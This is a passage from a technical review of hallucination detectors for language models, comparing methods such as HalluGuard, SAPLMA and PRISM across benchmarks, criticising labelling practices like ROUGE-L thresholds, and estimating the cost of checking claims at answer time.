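| HalluGuard | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Inside (EigenScore) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| RACE | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.52 |

HalluGuard scores highest with either set of labels, but its score of 0.72 is about what Dubanowska and colleagues got on RAGTruth by flagging every business description. They tested that rule on a different model with different labels, so the similar scores don't show that HalluGuard is only detecting which task a response comes from. Separate results for RAGTruth's three tasks would show whether it is.

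In another experiment, the detectors helped a model choose between partial answers as it wrote them. With HalluGuard, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 rose from 72.7% to 81.0%. On Natural, a set of instruction-following tasks, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 55.2% to 71.0%. The best of the other detectors reached 78.0% on MATH-500 and 68.6% on Natural, which means that much of the benefit did not depend on HalluGuard's formula.

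Zeng and colleagues also tested detectors on the 1,500 snowballing questions from Zhang, Press and colleagues. For Llama-2-70B, HalluGuard's AUROC reached 0.98, compared with 0.89 for Inside. But every question of a given kind has the same correct answer, so a detector can do well by responding to the words "Yes" and "No" without measuring how errors grow.

The evidence for the growth formula is weaker still. For the main comparison, Zeng and colleagues took the two components of their theory, added a little random noise, and compared the resulting curve with the theoretical one. The curves have similar shapes because one comes from the other. The researchers also checked, in a small GPT-2 model, that part of the score follows the real growth of disturbances over 18 steps. This tests the approximation, but not whether such growth leads to false statements.

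The paper's counts of errors by type also need care. Of 3,499 errors on Natural, it attributes 88.9% to reasoning and 11.1% to factual mistakes. On MATH-500 it reports 1,985 wrong answers, with 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual ones, but those add up to only 1,965. The paper gives the factual share as 1.9%, and 19 is only 1.0% of the total, so the intended number may have been 39. Most mistakes in mathematics would still be reasoning errors after that correction. But these counts separate reasoning errors from factual ones, whereas the inequality separates repeated errors from varying ones, so the counts can't confirm that the inequality's two parts measure the right things.

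The reported results have other inconsistencies. One table lists an AUROC of 0.785 on TruthfulQA, above the stated best of 0.771. For GPT-2, Mistral-7B and QwQ-32B, the same three detection figures appear under TruthfulQA in one table and under HaluEval, a different benchmark, in another. These may be copying errors, but they are a good reason to wait for an independent replication.

The independent evidence so far is discouraging. HalluGuard did little better than chance in comparisons by Fang and colleagues, even though the answers came from reasoning models, which its growth term should suit. An unrelated system with the same name, described in *HalluGuard* (2026), is a small reasoning model that checks claims against documents, and its results are easy to mistake for a replication. Its 84.4% on RAGTruth is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims,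 so it can't be compared with the AUROC of 0.846.

### Do trained detectors work on new data?

A developer could train a classifier on labelled hallucinations to learn what they have in common, instead of deriving a score from theory. If hallucinations from different sources share a pattern in the hidden states, a classifier trained on one collection should work on another.

Dubanowska and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B. They trained several classifiers on hidden states from RAGTruth, including a logistic regression, which is one of the simplest probes, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Another classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many rarely active parts. They also tested SAPLMA, an established neural-network probe, and ReDeEP, whose settings they tuned on RAGTruth.

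For the new data, they had the model answer questions from SQuAD about short Wikipedia passages, and Llama-3-70B labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Random forest | 0.70 | 0.50 |

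Part of the drop probably occurs because the detector can no longer score well just by recognising the task. A logistic regression on the hidden states identified RAGTruth's business descriptions, where hallucinations are most common, with an AUROC of 1.0. But this does not explain the whole drop, because a logistic regression trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task had an AUROC of 0.69 on that task and 0.51 on SQuAD, even though both involve answering questions from a passage.

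Classifiers also transferred poorly between tasks within RAGTruth. Those trained on one task and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.65, with most close to 0.5. This comparison is less informative, because some of these classifiers were no better than chance even on the task they were trained for.

Detectors that aren't trained on labelled data can also have this problem. ReDeEP has only a few settings to adjust, such as which attention heads to include. With Llama-3-8B, its AUROC on Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents, was 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

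The definition of a hallucination changed along with the data. The original labels marked content that the text did not support, while the new ones marked answers that did not match a reference. A probe could have learned to recognise unsupported additions and still be poor at finding wrong short answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the new text and how much from the new definition.

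Other probes have transferred better when the tasks were more alike. In tests by Tan and colleagues on two sets of short factual questions, a probe trained on TriviaQA detected inconsistent errors in SciQ almost as well as one trained on SciQ itself, though the gap was wider for self-consistent errors. A probe can evidently learn something that applies beyond its training set, but this is far from being able to detect every kind of hallucination.

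Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that new methods, or a narrower definition of hallucination, could give better results. They suggest looking for specific faults instead, such as a lack of knowledge about the person or thing in the question, or a problem in how the model switches between the supplied text and its memory. The guessed founding year is an example of the first fault, and the neglected accounts are an example of the second. With a separate detector for each, the two faults would not have to look alike.

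### Learning from true statements alone

Better methods might solve the problem of poor transfer. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask what any detector could achieve, however powerful. Their setup has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements, and the detector doesn't know which world is real. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, and every one appears eventually. It can also check whether a statement is true in any given world, and whether the language model would produce it.

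At each step, the detector guesses whether the language model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, no matter how long that takes. Karbasi and colleagues prove that the detector can succeed exactly when a learner could work out which world is real from the same examples. For most infinite lists of worlds, the learner can't do this.

Suppose a set contains either every positive whole number or only those up to some limit, and a language model outputs the claim that the set contains them all. A detector has to judge this claim from examples of the set's members. If it has seen only the numbers 1 to 10, even many times over, the limit may be 10, in which case the model is wrong about 11, or the next example may be 11. For any detector, some set and some order of examples will make it settle on the wrong verdict or keep changing its verdict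 forever.

Karbasi and colleagues give an incorrect example of impossible detection, in which the true set contains the multiples of some unknown number. Detection is possible in this case because the smallest member of the set is the unknown number, and it will appear eventually. The mistake does not affect the proof.

The result changes if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. If the limit is 10, the statement "11 is in the set" will eventually appear labelled "false", and the detector can check whether the language model makes that claim. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with such labels, detection is possible for every collection of worlds that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They see this as support for training detectors on errors that experts have labelled.

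The successful detector simply reports that the model makes no false statements, and changes its answer only when it receives a labelled error that the model would also produce. If the model's only false statement is the millionth in the sequence, the detector will be wrong 999,999 times before it is right. The theorem doesn't contradict the SQuAD results, because its detector eventually receives a label for every statement, whereas the probes had to generalise from a limited number of labels.

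Both theorems also concern whether a model as a whole hallucinates, and we already know that all current language models sometimes produce false statements. A user needs to know whether a particular sentence is false, which the theorems do not address.

Karbasi and colleagues also assume that the model receives no prompts, every example is accurate, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. They argue that a negative result under such generous conditions suggests that detection is even harder in practice. That is convincing for noisy examples and limited time, but a practical detector also has an easier task. It doesn't have to succeed in every possible world, and it can check who runs Norvane without first working out every other true statement. They also assume that the set of true statements never changes, so an expert's correct label can't go out of date.

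### Is checking easier than answering?

A detector only has to accept or reject a statement, while a language model has to produce one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the authors connect the two tasks with a test they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in the test are valid ones from the training text, and half are errors chosen at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take the test if it accepts a statement whenever its probability for that statement is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The result is

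error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − *δ*

where the error rate is how often the model generates an error, the misclassification rate is how often it gets the Is-It-Valid test wrong, and *δ* measures miscalibration. To calculate *δ*, Kalai and colleagues take the statements that the model accepts and compare their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training text.

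Birthdays illustrate the formula. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid statements to possible errors is about 0.3%. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the test statements, it must generate errors at least 19.7% of the time. A related result about rare facts implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has finished this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

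The formula applies to errors from any source. A model can misclassify birthdays because there is no pattern to learn, or letter counts because it represents spelling badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The formula treats both kinds of mistake alike, so the minimum error rate it sets doesn't show where the errors come from.

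A good result on the Is-It-Valid test also doesn't guarantee a good hallucination detector. In the surname example, the model gives the city linked to each surname a probability of about 90% and is right for 901 of 1,000 new people. Each person has one right city and 99 wrong ones, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 99,000 possible errors.

On the Is-It-Valid test, the model accepts the linked city and rejects every other one. It therefore accepts 90.1% of the valid statements and rejects 99.9% of the random errors, for an accuracy of 95%. Random errors are easy to reject because the model assigns them low probability. But its own answers are all linked cities, to which it assigns high probability. It accepts all 1,000 of them, including the 99 that are wrong, so it is no better than chance at detecting its own errors.

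The formula covers only the model's own probabilities. A probe or a check against documents could do better, and a model with a high error rate isn't necessarily a poor classifier. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid statements is harder than classifying them, because generating an answer implicitly requires classifying every possible answer as valid or invalid.

The argument in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" that miscalibration is small applies to the first stage of training, before developers adjust the model's behaviour. The paper explains separately why hallucinations survive the later stages. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 10% chance of being right, it earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none, so optimising for these benchmarks rewards guessing. A detector then has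 to handle more answers that sound confident but have little support.

The formula also requires error-free training text and a fixed division between valid and invalid statements. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents from which the training text comes, with no separate notion of truth. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, so the claim that Lindqvist runs Norvane could count as a fact long after she left. In the newer work, "valid" can mean true, but her departure turns a valid statement into an error, so the training text is no longer error-free. Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained on such text to make more errors than their formula requires. The formula does not cover a detector with access to the company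 register, because that detector does not have to rely on the model's probabilities.

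## How should a detector be tested when errors have several sources?

A detector could catch almost every invented founding year, miss every answer that names a former chief executive, and still get a high AUROC if the test contained few outdated answers. Its score depends on which errors the testers collected and how they labelled them. Lamba and colleagues make a related criticism of current benchmarks, which often cover a single task, such as summarisation or question answering, and leave out how hallucinations develop.

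### The same answers for every detector

Before OpenHalDet, researchers had tested their detectors on different models, datasets and prompts, so a higher AUROC could simply come from an easier test. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on the same answers with the same labels. The answers come from 17 datasets, which include trivia questions, news articles to summarise, programming problems and requests that need a software tool. Four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters answered all 17, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered seven. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B:

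| Detector | Questions | Summaries | Code | Tool use | Multilingual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| PRISM | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

PRISM is the probe from Zhang, Yu and colleagues that places a statement inside a question about its truth. It did best of the detectors on questions and summaries. EigenScore did best on code but was hardly better than chance on summaries. SAPLMA did best on tool use, and SelfCheckGPT did best on multilingual questions.

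Which detector scores higher also depends on the model. On RAGTruth with Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM scored 0.80 and MIND, another probe, scored 0.65. With Qwen3-8B, PRISM scored 0.60 and MIND 0.79, so a developer who chose between them using the Llama results would have picked the worse one for Qwen.

More access to the model did not guarantee better detection. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for black-box detectors, 0.665 for gray-box and 0.659 for white-box. But the white-box detectors ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and on each of the four main models the best of them beat every black-box and gray-box method by 0.04 to 0.06. Unlike the other methods, these top detectors, SAPLMA and MIND, had also learned from labelled answers to the same dataset, so the results don't show how much of their advantage came from the hidden states and how much from the labels.

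Li and colleagues use the test set to decide whether a high score indicates an error or a correct answer, a rule that makes weak detectors look better. A detector that ranks answers the wrong way round, with an AUROC of 0.40, therefore gets 0.60. The effect is largest on small test sets. The smallest test set for Llama-3.2-3B has 33 programming answers, and a detector that scored them at random would average an AUROC of about 0.59 under this rule.

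They also measured running time, using Llama-3.2-3B and up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds per 100 examples and SAPLMA took 4.6. Most methods that need five extra answers took between 434 and 453 seconds, nearly 100 times as long. Almost all of that time was spent generating the answers. Semantic entropy took 444 seconds, of which only about 7 were spent comparing meanings and calculating the score. One sampling method, SAR, is listed at 5.1 seconds, which probably leaves out the time needed to generate its five answers.

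SAPLMA's 4.6 seconds doesn't include the work of labelling its training answers. In the timing test, it trained on at most 60 answers per dataset and its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.72 on the full versions of the same four datasets. Some of that gap could be due to chance, because each test set in the timing test had only about 20 answers.

### How an overall score hides a weak source

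When all errors face the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is a weighted average. If a test has *E*₁ errors of one type and *E*₂ of another, and the detector's AUROCs for them are *A*₁ and *A*₂, then

overall AUROC = (*E*₁ × *A*₁ + *E*₂ × *A*₂) / (*E*₁ + *E*₂)

In the tests by Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 errors that depended strongly on the person's name and 7,381 that did not. Assume that a detector scores 0.60 on the first type and 0.90 on the second. Its overall AUROC is

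(1,406 × 0.60 + 7,381 × 0.90) / 8,787 ≈ 0.85

which looks respectable, although the detector is poor at catching the first type. If it became no better than chance on those errors, the overall score would still be 0.84. A change that small is easy to miss. In OpenHalDet, the 95% margin of error for PRISM on trivia questions is about 0.017 in either direction, even with 1,964 answers.

The mix of errors is different for well-known people. In the most-viewed group, 14% of answers were errors that depended on the name and 34% were other errors, so the same detector would score (14 × 0.60 + 34 × 0.90) / 48, or about 0.81. This assumes that the AUROCs for the two kinds of error stay at 0.60 and 0.90, but they may change because a test on famous people also has different correct answers.

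If a paper reports the two AUROCs separately, developers can repeat this calculation with the mix of errors their own users encounter. They can't do that with a single figure of 0.85. Separate results for each task don't solve the problem either, because wrong answers to trivia questions can include outdated names, guesses based on surnames and inventions.

### When the prompt contains the answers

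A detector can also get a high score because of how the researchers built the test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the model's prompt contained both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and the detectors had to tell these apart instead of judging answers the model wrote.

One of the four is HaluEval, which uses answer pairs that ChatGPT generated. DRIFT, a probe by Hussain and Kantarcioglu that uses changes in the hidden states between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The model's own errors may also be harder to detect than ChatGPT's, but a drop of 0.34 is a strong reason not to rely on the 0.96 score.

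A simple measure of text similarity scored 0.98 on HaluEval without using a language model. This is weaker evidence that the test is flawed, because the published formula compares the hallucinated answer with the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have.

OpenHalDet avoids this problem by having models write their own answers, including to the HaluEval questions. But the two studies' results differ even on RAGTruth, which has no answers in the prompt. SAPLMA scored 0.46 there in PARALLAX and 0.78 in OpenHalDet with Llama-3.1-8B.

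The two tests share the RAGTruth name but little else. Li and colleagues collected new answers and had GPT-4o-mini label them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used Llama-3.3-70B with the original human labels, which apply to responses from older models, so their probe probably used hidden states from a model that had not written the answers. They report that every score fell between 0.43 and 0.57 and conclude that no method can reliably detect errors in RAGTruth, but their results table includes scores of 0.78 and 0.39.

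### How reliable are the labels?

Many researchers label answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If that series has *L* words, the answer *a* and the reference *r*, the score is

2*L* / (*a* + *r*)

A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its word-overlap score against the reference is below 0.3. If the reference is "1987" and the model writes "Norvane Instruments was founded in 1987", the score is 2/7, or 0.29, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Founded in 1987" and the model writes "Founded in 1978", the score is 4/6, or 0.67, so the wrong answer counts as correct.

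Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared ROUGE-L with human judgement on 200 answers, including many where ROUGE-L disagreed with a GPT-4o-mini judge. People considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the judge labelled this way. Both figures would probably be higher on a random sample, because this one included so many disputed cases.

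The choice of labels can change which detector looks best. On Mistral-7B's answers to questions from Google searches, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.87 with ROUGE-L labels, perplexity 0.85 and semantic entropy 0.84. With the judge's labels, EigenScore fell to 0.67, perplexity to 0.58 and semantic entropy to 0.73, so semantic entropy went from last to first. The paper reports perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower score, and the fall relative to the original score is 31%. Some scores rose instead, such as perplexity's on Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers, from 0.73 to 0.79.

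Answer length explains part of the difference. Long answers get low ROUGE-L scores even when they are right, and EigenScore rises with answer length, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 on the two models. The label and the detector can therefore agree because an answer is long, whether or not it is correct. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the text of Mistral's answers without changing any facts, an AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

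Answers that the judge labeled wrong also tended to be longer. In a test with example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten samples from Mistral had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. Tests of a new detector should therefore check that it outperforms answer length.

#### Errors and biases of a model judge

A judge's random mistakes make every detector look worse. Suppose a share *p* of the answers that the judge labels as hallucinations really are hallucinations, and a share *q* of those it labels as correct really are correct. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score,

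measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*p* + *q* − 1)

With *p* at 0.85 and *q* at 0.95, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would get 0.82.

Bias in a judge is worse than random error because it can favour one detector over another. If a judge tends to mark hesitant answers as wrong, a detector that responds to hesitant wording will score too well. A judge may also accept a popular misconception that the answering model shares. OpenHalDet limits this risk by giving its judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reference answers and, where available, known wrong ones. But Li and colleagues warn that the quality of their labels depends on those references. This could matter most for summaries, since an accurate summary may differ greatly from the reference.

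A single accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough, because the judge may be better on some sources of error than on others. People should check a sample of its labels for each source.

#### References that have expired

OpenHalDet takes its questions and reference answers from existing datasets, including TriviaQA from 2017. These answers can go out of date, just as a model's knowledge can. If a test's reference answer still names Anna Lindqvist as chief executive, the judge will label her name correct and her successor's name a hallucination.

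Outdated reference answers penalise the detectors with the best evidence. Suppose a test has 100 questions about company heads and the model's answers all match the reference answers, but 20 of the names are out of date. A detector with access to the company register flags those 20, and the test counts them as false alarms. A detector without the register can pass all 100 answers and get a perfect score. Each reference answer should therefore have a start date and, if it has expired, an end date, and the tester should check that it is still correct on the day the model answers.

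#### Answers in which the model declines

Researchers also treat "I don't know" replies differently. Li and colleagues exclude them, while Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers and 30 "I don't know" replies, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 for telling the wrong answers from correct ones and 0.99 for telling the "I don't know" replies from correct answers. Its overall AUROC is 0.60 under the first rule and 0.83 under the second, even though readers can easily recognize an "I don't know" reply without a detector.

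Excluding refusals is better for this purpose, but it makes models harder to compare. A cautious model declines many of the questions it is unsure about, so its remaining errors may be more confident and harder to detect. The test results should include how often each model declined.

### Labelling errors by their source

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, label a model's errors by how it responds to different versions of the same question. They put each question to the model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for how it chooses words. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, they call it a "confabulation" when the model never expresses uncertainty, and don't count it as a hallucination when the model expresses uncertainty at least once.

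In a re-evaluation of 14 hallucination methods on two models, detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either type of hallucination. Hidden states were more useful than the models' output for detecting confabulations. Of 24 surveyed authors of hallucination papers, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

Under these labels, a confident false answer given to a user does not count as a hallucination if the model admits uncertainty when the prompt is worded differently. The detectors may have flagged some of these answers because they detected real uncertainty, which is what a user would want.

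A lucky guess can also cause a confabulation to be labeled a semantic illusion. If a model guesses independently among ten plausible founding years, it has a 96% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 30 attempts (1 − 0.9³⁰), even if it has learned nothing about the company. With the roughly ten paraphrases that Kim and colleagues recommend, the chance is still 65%. For a typical semantic illusion in their data, only 13% to 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer, so guessing could explain some of these labels.

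Paraphrasing also leaves several sources in one group. The model may give "Lindqvist" and "French" under every wording, so both would be confabulations, but a newer document corrects the first and a biography the second. Separating them requires changes that alter the evidence:

| Suspected source | Change to the input | Result that supports the label |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | Ask about an earlier date | The answer stays the same and is now correct |
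| Spurious correlation | Swap the cue, such as the surname | The answer follows the new cue |
| Missing knowledge | Supply a text that contains the fact | The answer becomes correct |
| Context neglect | Show the relevant line on its own | The answer becomes correct |
| Error cascade | Correct the first error and let the model continue | The later statement becomes correct |

For example, a tester could change Paul Moreau's name to Paul Tanaka. If the model then calls him Japanese, it is probably relying on the surname. This works best with invented people, because a new name could match a real person the model has learned about.

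Some changes repair errors from more than one source. Giving the model a biography of Moreau would correct its answer about his nationality whether it had guessed from his surname or picked a country at random. The tester should therefore try all the relevant changes and allow an error to have several labels. Errors that none of the changes repair should go in a separate group of unknown source.

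Models also vary without any change to the input, so the tester needs to repeat the original question as well. For the last three rows, the effect of a change is

share correct after the change − share correct without it

If the model gives the right revenue in 2 of 20 attempts with the full accounts and in 17 of 20 with the relevant line alone, the effect is a 0.75 increase in the success rate. Repeated attempts like these are much better evidence than a single success.

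The tester should not label errors with the same signal that a detector uses. Bouke's detector measures how much an answer's probability changes when the supplied text is removed. If the tester used that change to label context neglect, the detector would score well because the labels came from its own signal.

### Comparing sources fairly

Each group of errors should be compared with similar correct answers. For example, outdated names of chief executives should be compared with current ones, and wrong guesses about nationality with right ones. Otherwise, a detector can score well just by recognising questions about chief executives. The formula for the overall AUROC no longer applies exactly when each source has its own set of correct answers, but the separate scores are more informative.

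Testers should also report the share of errors from each source that the detector catches at a single threshold, such as the one that flags 10% of all correct answers, because the source of an error won't be known when the detector is in use. Each group must be large enough to give a reasonably precise estimate. With 100 errors and 100 correct answers, a measured AUROC of 0.60 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08.

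A detector trained on labelled errors should also be tested on a source of error that was absent from its training. OpenHalDet trains such detectors on 60% of a dataset and tests them on 20% of the same dataset, which shows how well they recognise errors like those in training. A tester could instead train a probe on stale answers, biased guesses and context neglect, test it on error cascades, and then repeat this with each source left out in turn. All versions of a question should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a probe trained on the original Norvane briefing and tested on a corrected one may recognise the company rather than signs of error.

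Testers must settle whether a high or a low score signals an error before they run this test. In a transfer experiment by Hussain and Kantarcioglu, DRIFT was trained on RAGTruth and scored 0.31 on another dataset, HaluBench, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. OpenHalDet's rule would have hidden this failure by reversing the direction of the score, which changes the result to 0.69.

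### What existing benchmarks cover

Several test sets already isolate one source or use one of these changes:

| Test set | What it isolates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *HoH* | Outdated documents, with current and old answers | A comparison of detectors |
| Invented people from Wang, Dong and colleagues | Guesses from surnames | True answers for the new people |
| Scientist questions from Hu and colleagues | Misleading associations, with profiles to correct them | Other sources of error |
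| RAGTruth | Statements that the text does not support | Why the model made them |
| *AgentHallu* | The first step that led to a wrong answer | Whether the step came from old knowledge or bias |

None of them covers all the sources or holds out an entire source. Cheang and colleagues came closest to holding one out by training a model to decline on one group of errors and testing it on the other. But they were testing refusal, and their two groups do not correspond to single sources.

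Most detector results have not been checked on the strongest current models. Li and colleagues tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu went up to 72 billion. Neither study included a closed commercial model. Model size doesn't affect detector scores consistently, so we can't safely predict how the detectors would perform on stronger models. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT scored 0.59 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.81 with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but on HaluBench it scored 0.90 with both.

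Experiments with newer models fill only part of the gap. Wang, Dong and colleagues had only black-box signals from GPT-5, and Hu and colleagues measured error rates for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but did not test detectors on them. An outside researcher could run the black-box detectors on GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon and use the changes described above to label the errors. Only the developers could test probes on those models' hidden states in the same way.

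## How can checks be combined at answer time, and what do they cost?

A tester can make 20 attempts to find out why a model wrote "$5.0m", but at answer time a reader is waiting. The system has to decide which claims to check, which checks to use, and what to do when a check finds nothing.

### Matching checks to sources

| Source of error | Evidence needed | Check that supplies it | What the check still misses |
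|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | A record that covers the date in question | Entailment check that compares dates, against a register or similar record | Changes that the record does not yet include |
| Spurious correlation | A document about the individual case | Search and entailment check, or removing the cue and asking again | Wrong guesses when no document exists, since removing the cue exposes a guess but not whether it is wrong |
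| Missing knowledge | A document that contains the fact, or signs of uncertainty in the model | Search and entailment check, agreement between samples, or a probe | Guesses that the model repeats, when no document exists |
| Context neglect | The relevant line of the supplied text | Exact comparison or entailment check against that text | Mistakes in the text itself |
| Error cascade | Separate evidence for each premise | Check of the premises and of the inference, with a record of which claims depend on which | Premises that the record leaves out |

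The kind of claim is a better basis for choosing a check than the source of the error, listed in the left-hand column. At answer time, a system can usually identify the kind of claim, but it can't identify the source of an error. A claim about who holds an office may be out of date, a claim about an obscure person may be a guess from the name, and a percentage probably depends on earlier figures.

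Some checks in the table take more computation than they seem to. Tong and colleagues consistently improved detection by adding a second round of keyword removal to their search for misleading cues, but the extra round requires more runs of the model.

Step-by-step detectors must miss cascades if they only compare each step with the one before. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) argues that all step-by-step detectors must miss them, but those that also compare the $5.0m with the accounts can catch them.

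### A working order

The system first decides whether there is anything to check. A poem about Norvane needs no fact-checking, but a slogan might include a false founding date, so the system should look at the answer as well as the request. It then splits the answer into claims and records which ones depend on others.

The next step is to send each claim to a suitable check. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), each claim comes with a type and the location of its source. The verifier fetches the source itself and rejects the claim if it can't. It mechanically compares exact claims, such as a stored amount, with the source. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model that receives only the claim and the cited passage. *ScientistOne* (2026), a system for automated research, divides claims more finely. It compares numbers with the experimental log, allowing for differences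 in units, and has a language model judge whether a cited paper's abstract supports the claim made about the paper.

Evidence also has to be about the same thing as the claim. The verifier in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) compares the company, period, definition, accounting basis, scope, units and source version before it uses a figure. For example, Norvane's annual revenue of $4.2m doesn't contradict a claim that it earned $1.1m in one quarter. The verifier labels claims that matching evidence refutes separately from claims it can't resolve, and counts only the refuted ones as errors.

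The system then acts on the verdicts. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) recommends that a claim with an unknown status should never count as supported. The possible harm from an error and the cost of checking affect what the system does next, but they don't change the verdict. In the Norvane briefing, the possible actions are:

- **Answer:** keep the previous year's revenue of $4.0m, which the accounts support.
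- **Correct:** replace $5.0m with $4.2m, then recalculate the growth.
- **Qualify:** if the register has no recent entry, write that Lindqvist was chief executive at the end of last year.
- **Abstain:** leave out Moreau's nationality if no biography turns up.

Some checks can run before the model has finished writing. *LettucePrevent* (2026) runs a detector during generation. A simple detector that checks numbers against the source text cut numeric hallucinations by more than 60% in every model tested and added little delay. A more general detector reduced hallucinations significantly in only one model, by 26.6%. A number check could have stopped the $5.0m before the model used it. But if it accepted only numbers that appear in the accounts, it would also reject the correct growth figure of 5% unless the accounts stated it.

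### Counting the work

Take an answer with *T* tokens, *m* claims and *n* steps:

- Drawing *k* more samples of the whole answer means generating *k* × *T* tokens.
- Checking every claim against *d* documents takes *m* × *d* entailment checks.
- Checking every step takes *n* checks. If each one rereads the answer up to that point, they read about *T* × (*n* + 1) / 2 tokens in total.

The amount of text read in step checks grows faster than the answer. Doubling the answer's length doubles both *T* and *n*, so the total roughly quadruples.

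Now imagine a longer Norvane briefing with 1,500 tokens and 50 sentences. It makes 40 checkable claims, of which 36 are right. The system routes them as follows:

| Kind of claim | Number | Check | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures from the accounts | 16 | Compare with the accounts | 16 comparisons |
| Calculated figures | 6 | Recalculate from checked inputs | 6 calculations |
| Current office holders | 4 | Search the company register | 4 searches, 4 entailment checks |
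| Other background | 14 | Search for five documents each | 14 searches, 70 entailment checks |

If a search takes 300 milliseconds, an entailment check takes 50, and the arithmetic takes almost no time, the total is 18 × 0.3 + 74 × 0.05 = 9.1 seconds. Finding five documents for each of the 40 claims and running an entailment check on each document would take 40 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.05 = 22 seconds. Resampling the briefing ten times would mean generating 15,000 tokens, which takes five minutes at 50 tokens per second. Checking each sentence against everything before it would mean reading about 38,000 tokens.

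Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. It may save less time than expected, since in *Grounding Probes* (2026) two checks running together took 1.33 times as long as the slower one alone. Some checks also have to wait for others. For example, the system can't recalculate the growth until it has checked the revenue.

Probes add very little time if the system already has the hidden states. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured 0.15 to 5.62 ms for its probes, while Llama-2-7B took about 4.3 seconds to write an answer. Resampling is far slower, as Li and colleagues also found. But the fastest detector may not be accurate enough. On TruthfulQA, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.615 for a detector that takes 2 ms and 0.751 for SAPLMA, which takes 111 ms.

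Smaller models can also reduce the computation needed for evidence checks. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small entailment model judged claims about as usefully as the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b. They report a more than 100-fold reduction in computation, but their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens show only a 29-fold reduction. The larger figure may include scoring each claim five times with the language model.

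### HaluGate, a staged system

vLLM is an open-source project for running language models. In December 2025 it introduced HaluGate, which checks answers in three stages, each with its own small model. As vLLM (2025) describes it:

1. A classifier reads the user's request and decides whether the answer will need fact-checking.
2. If it will, a detector reads the source text, the question and the answer, and marks the parts of the answer that the source doesn't support.
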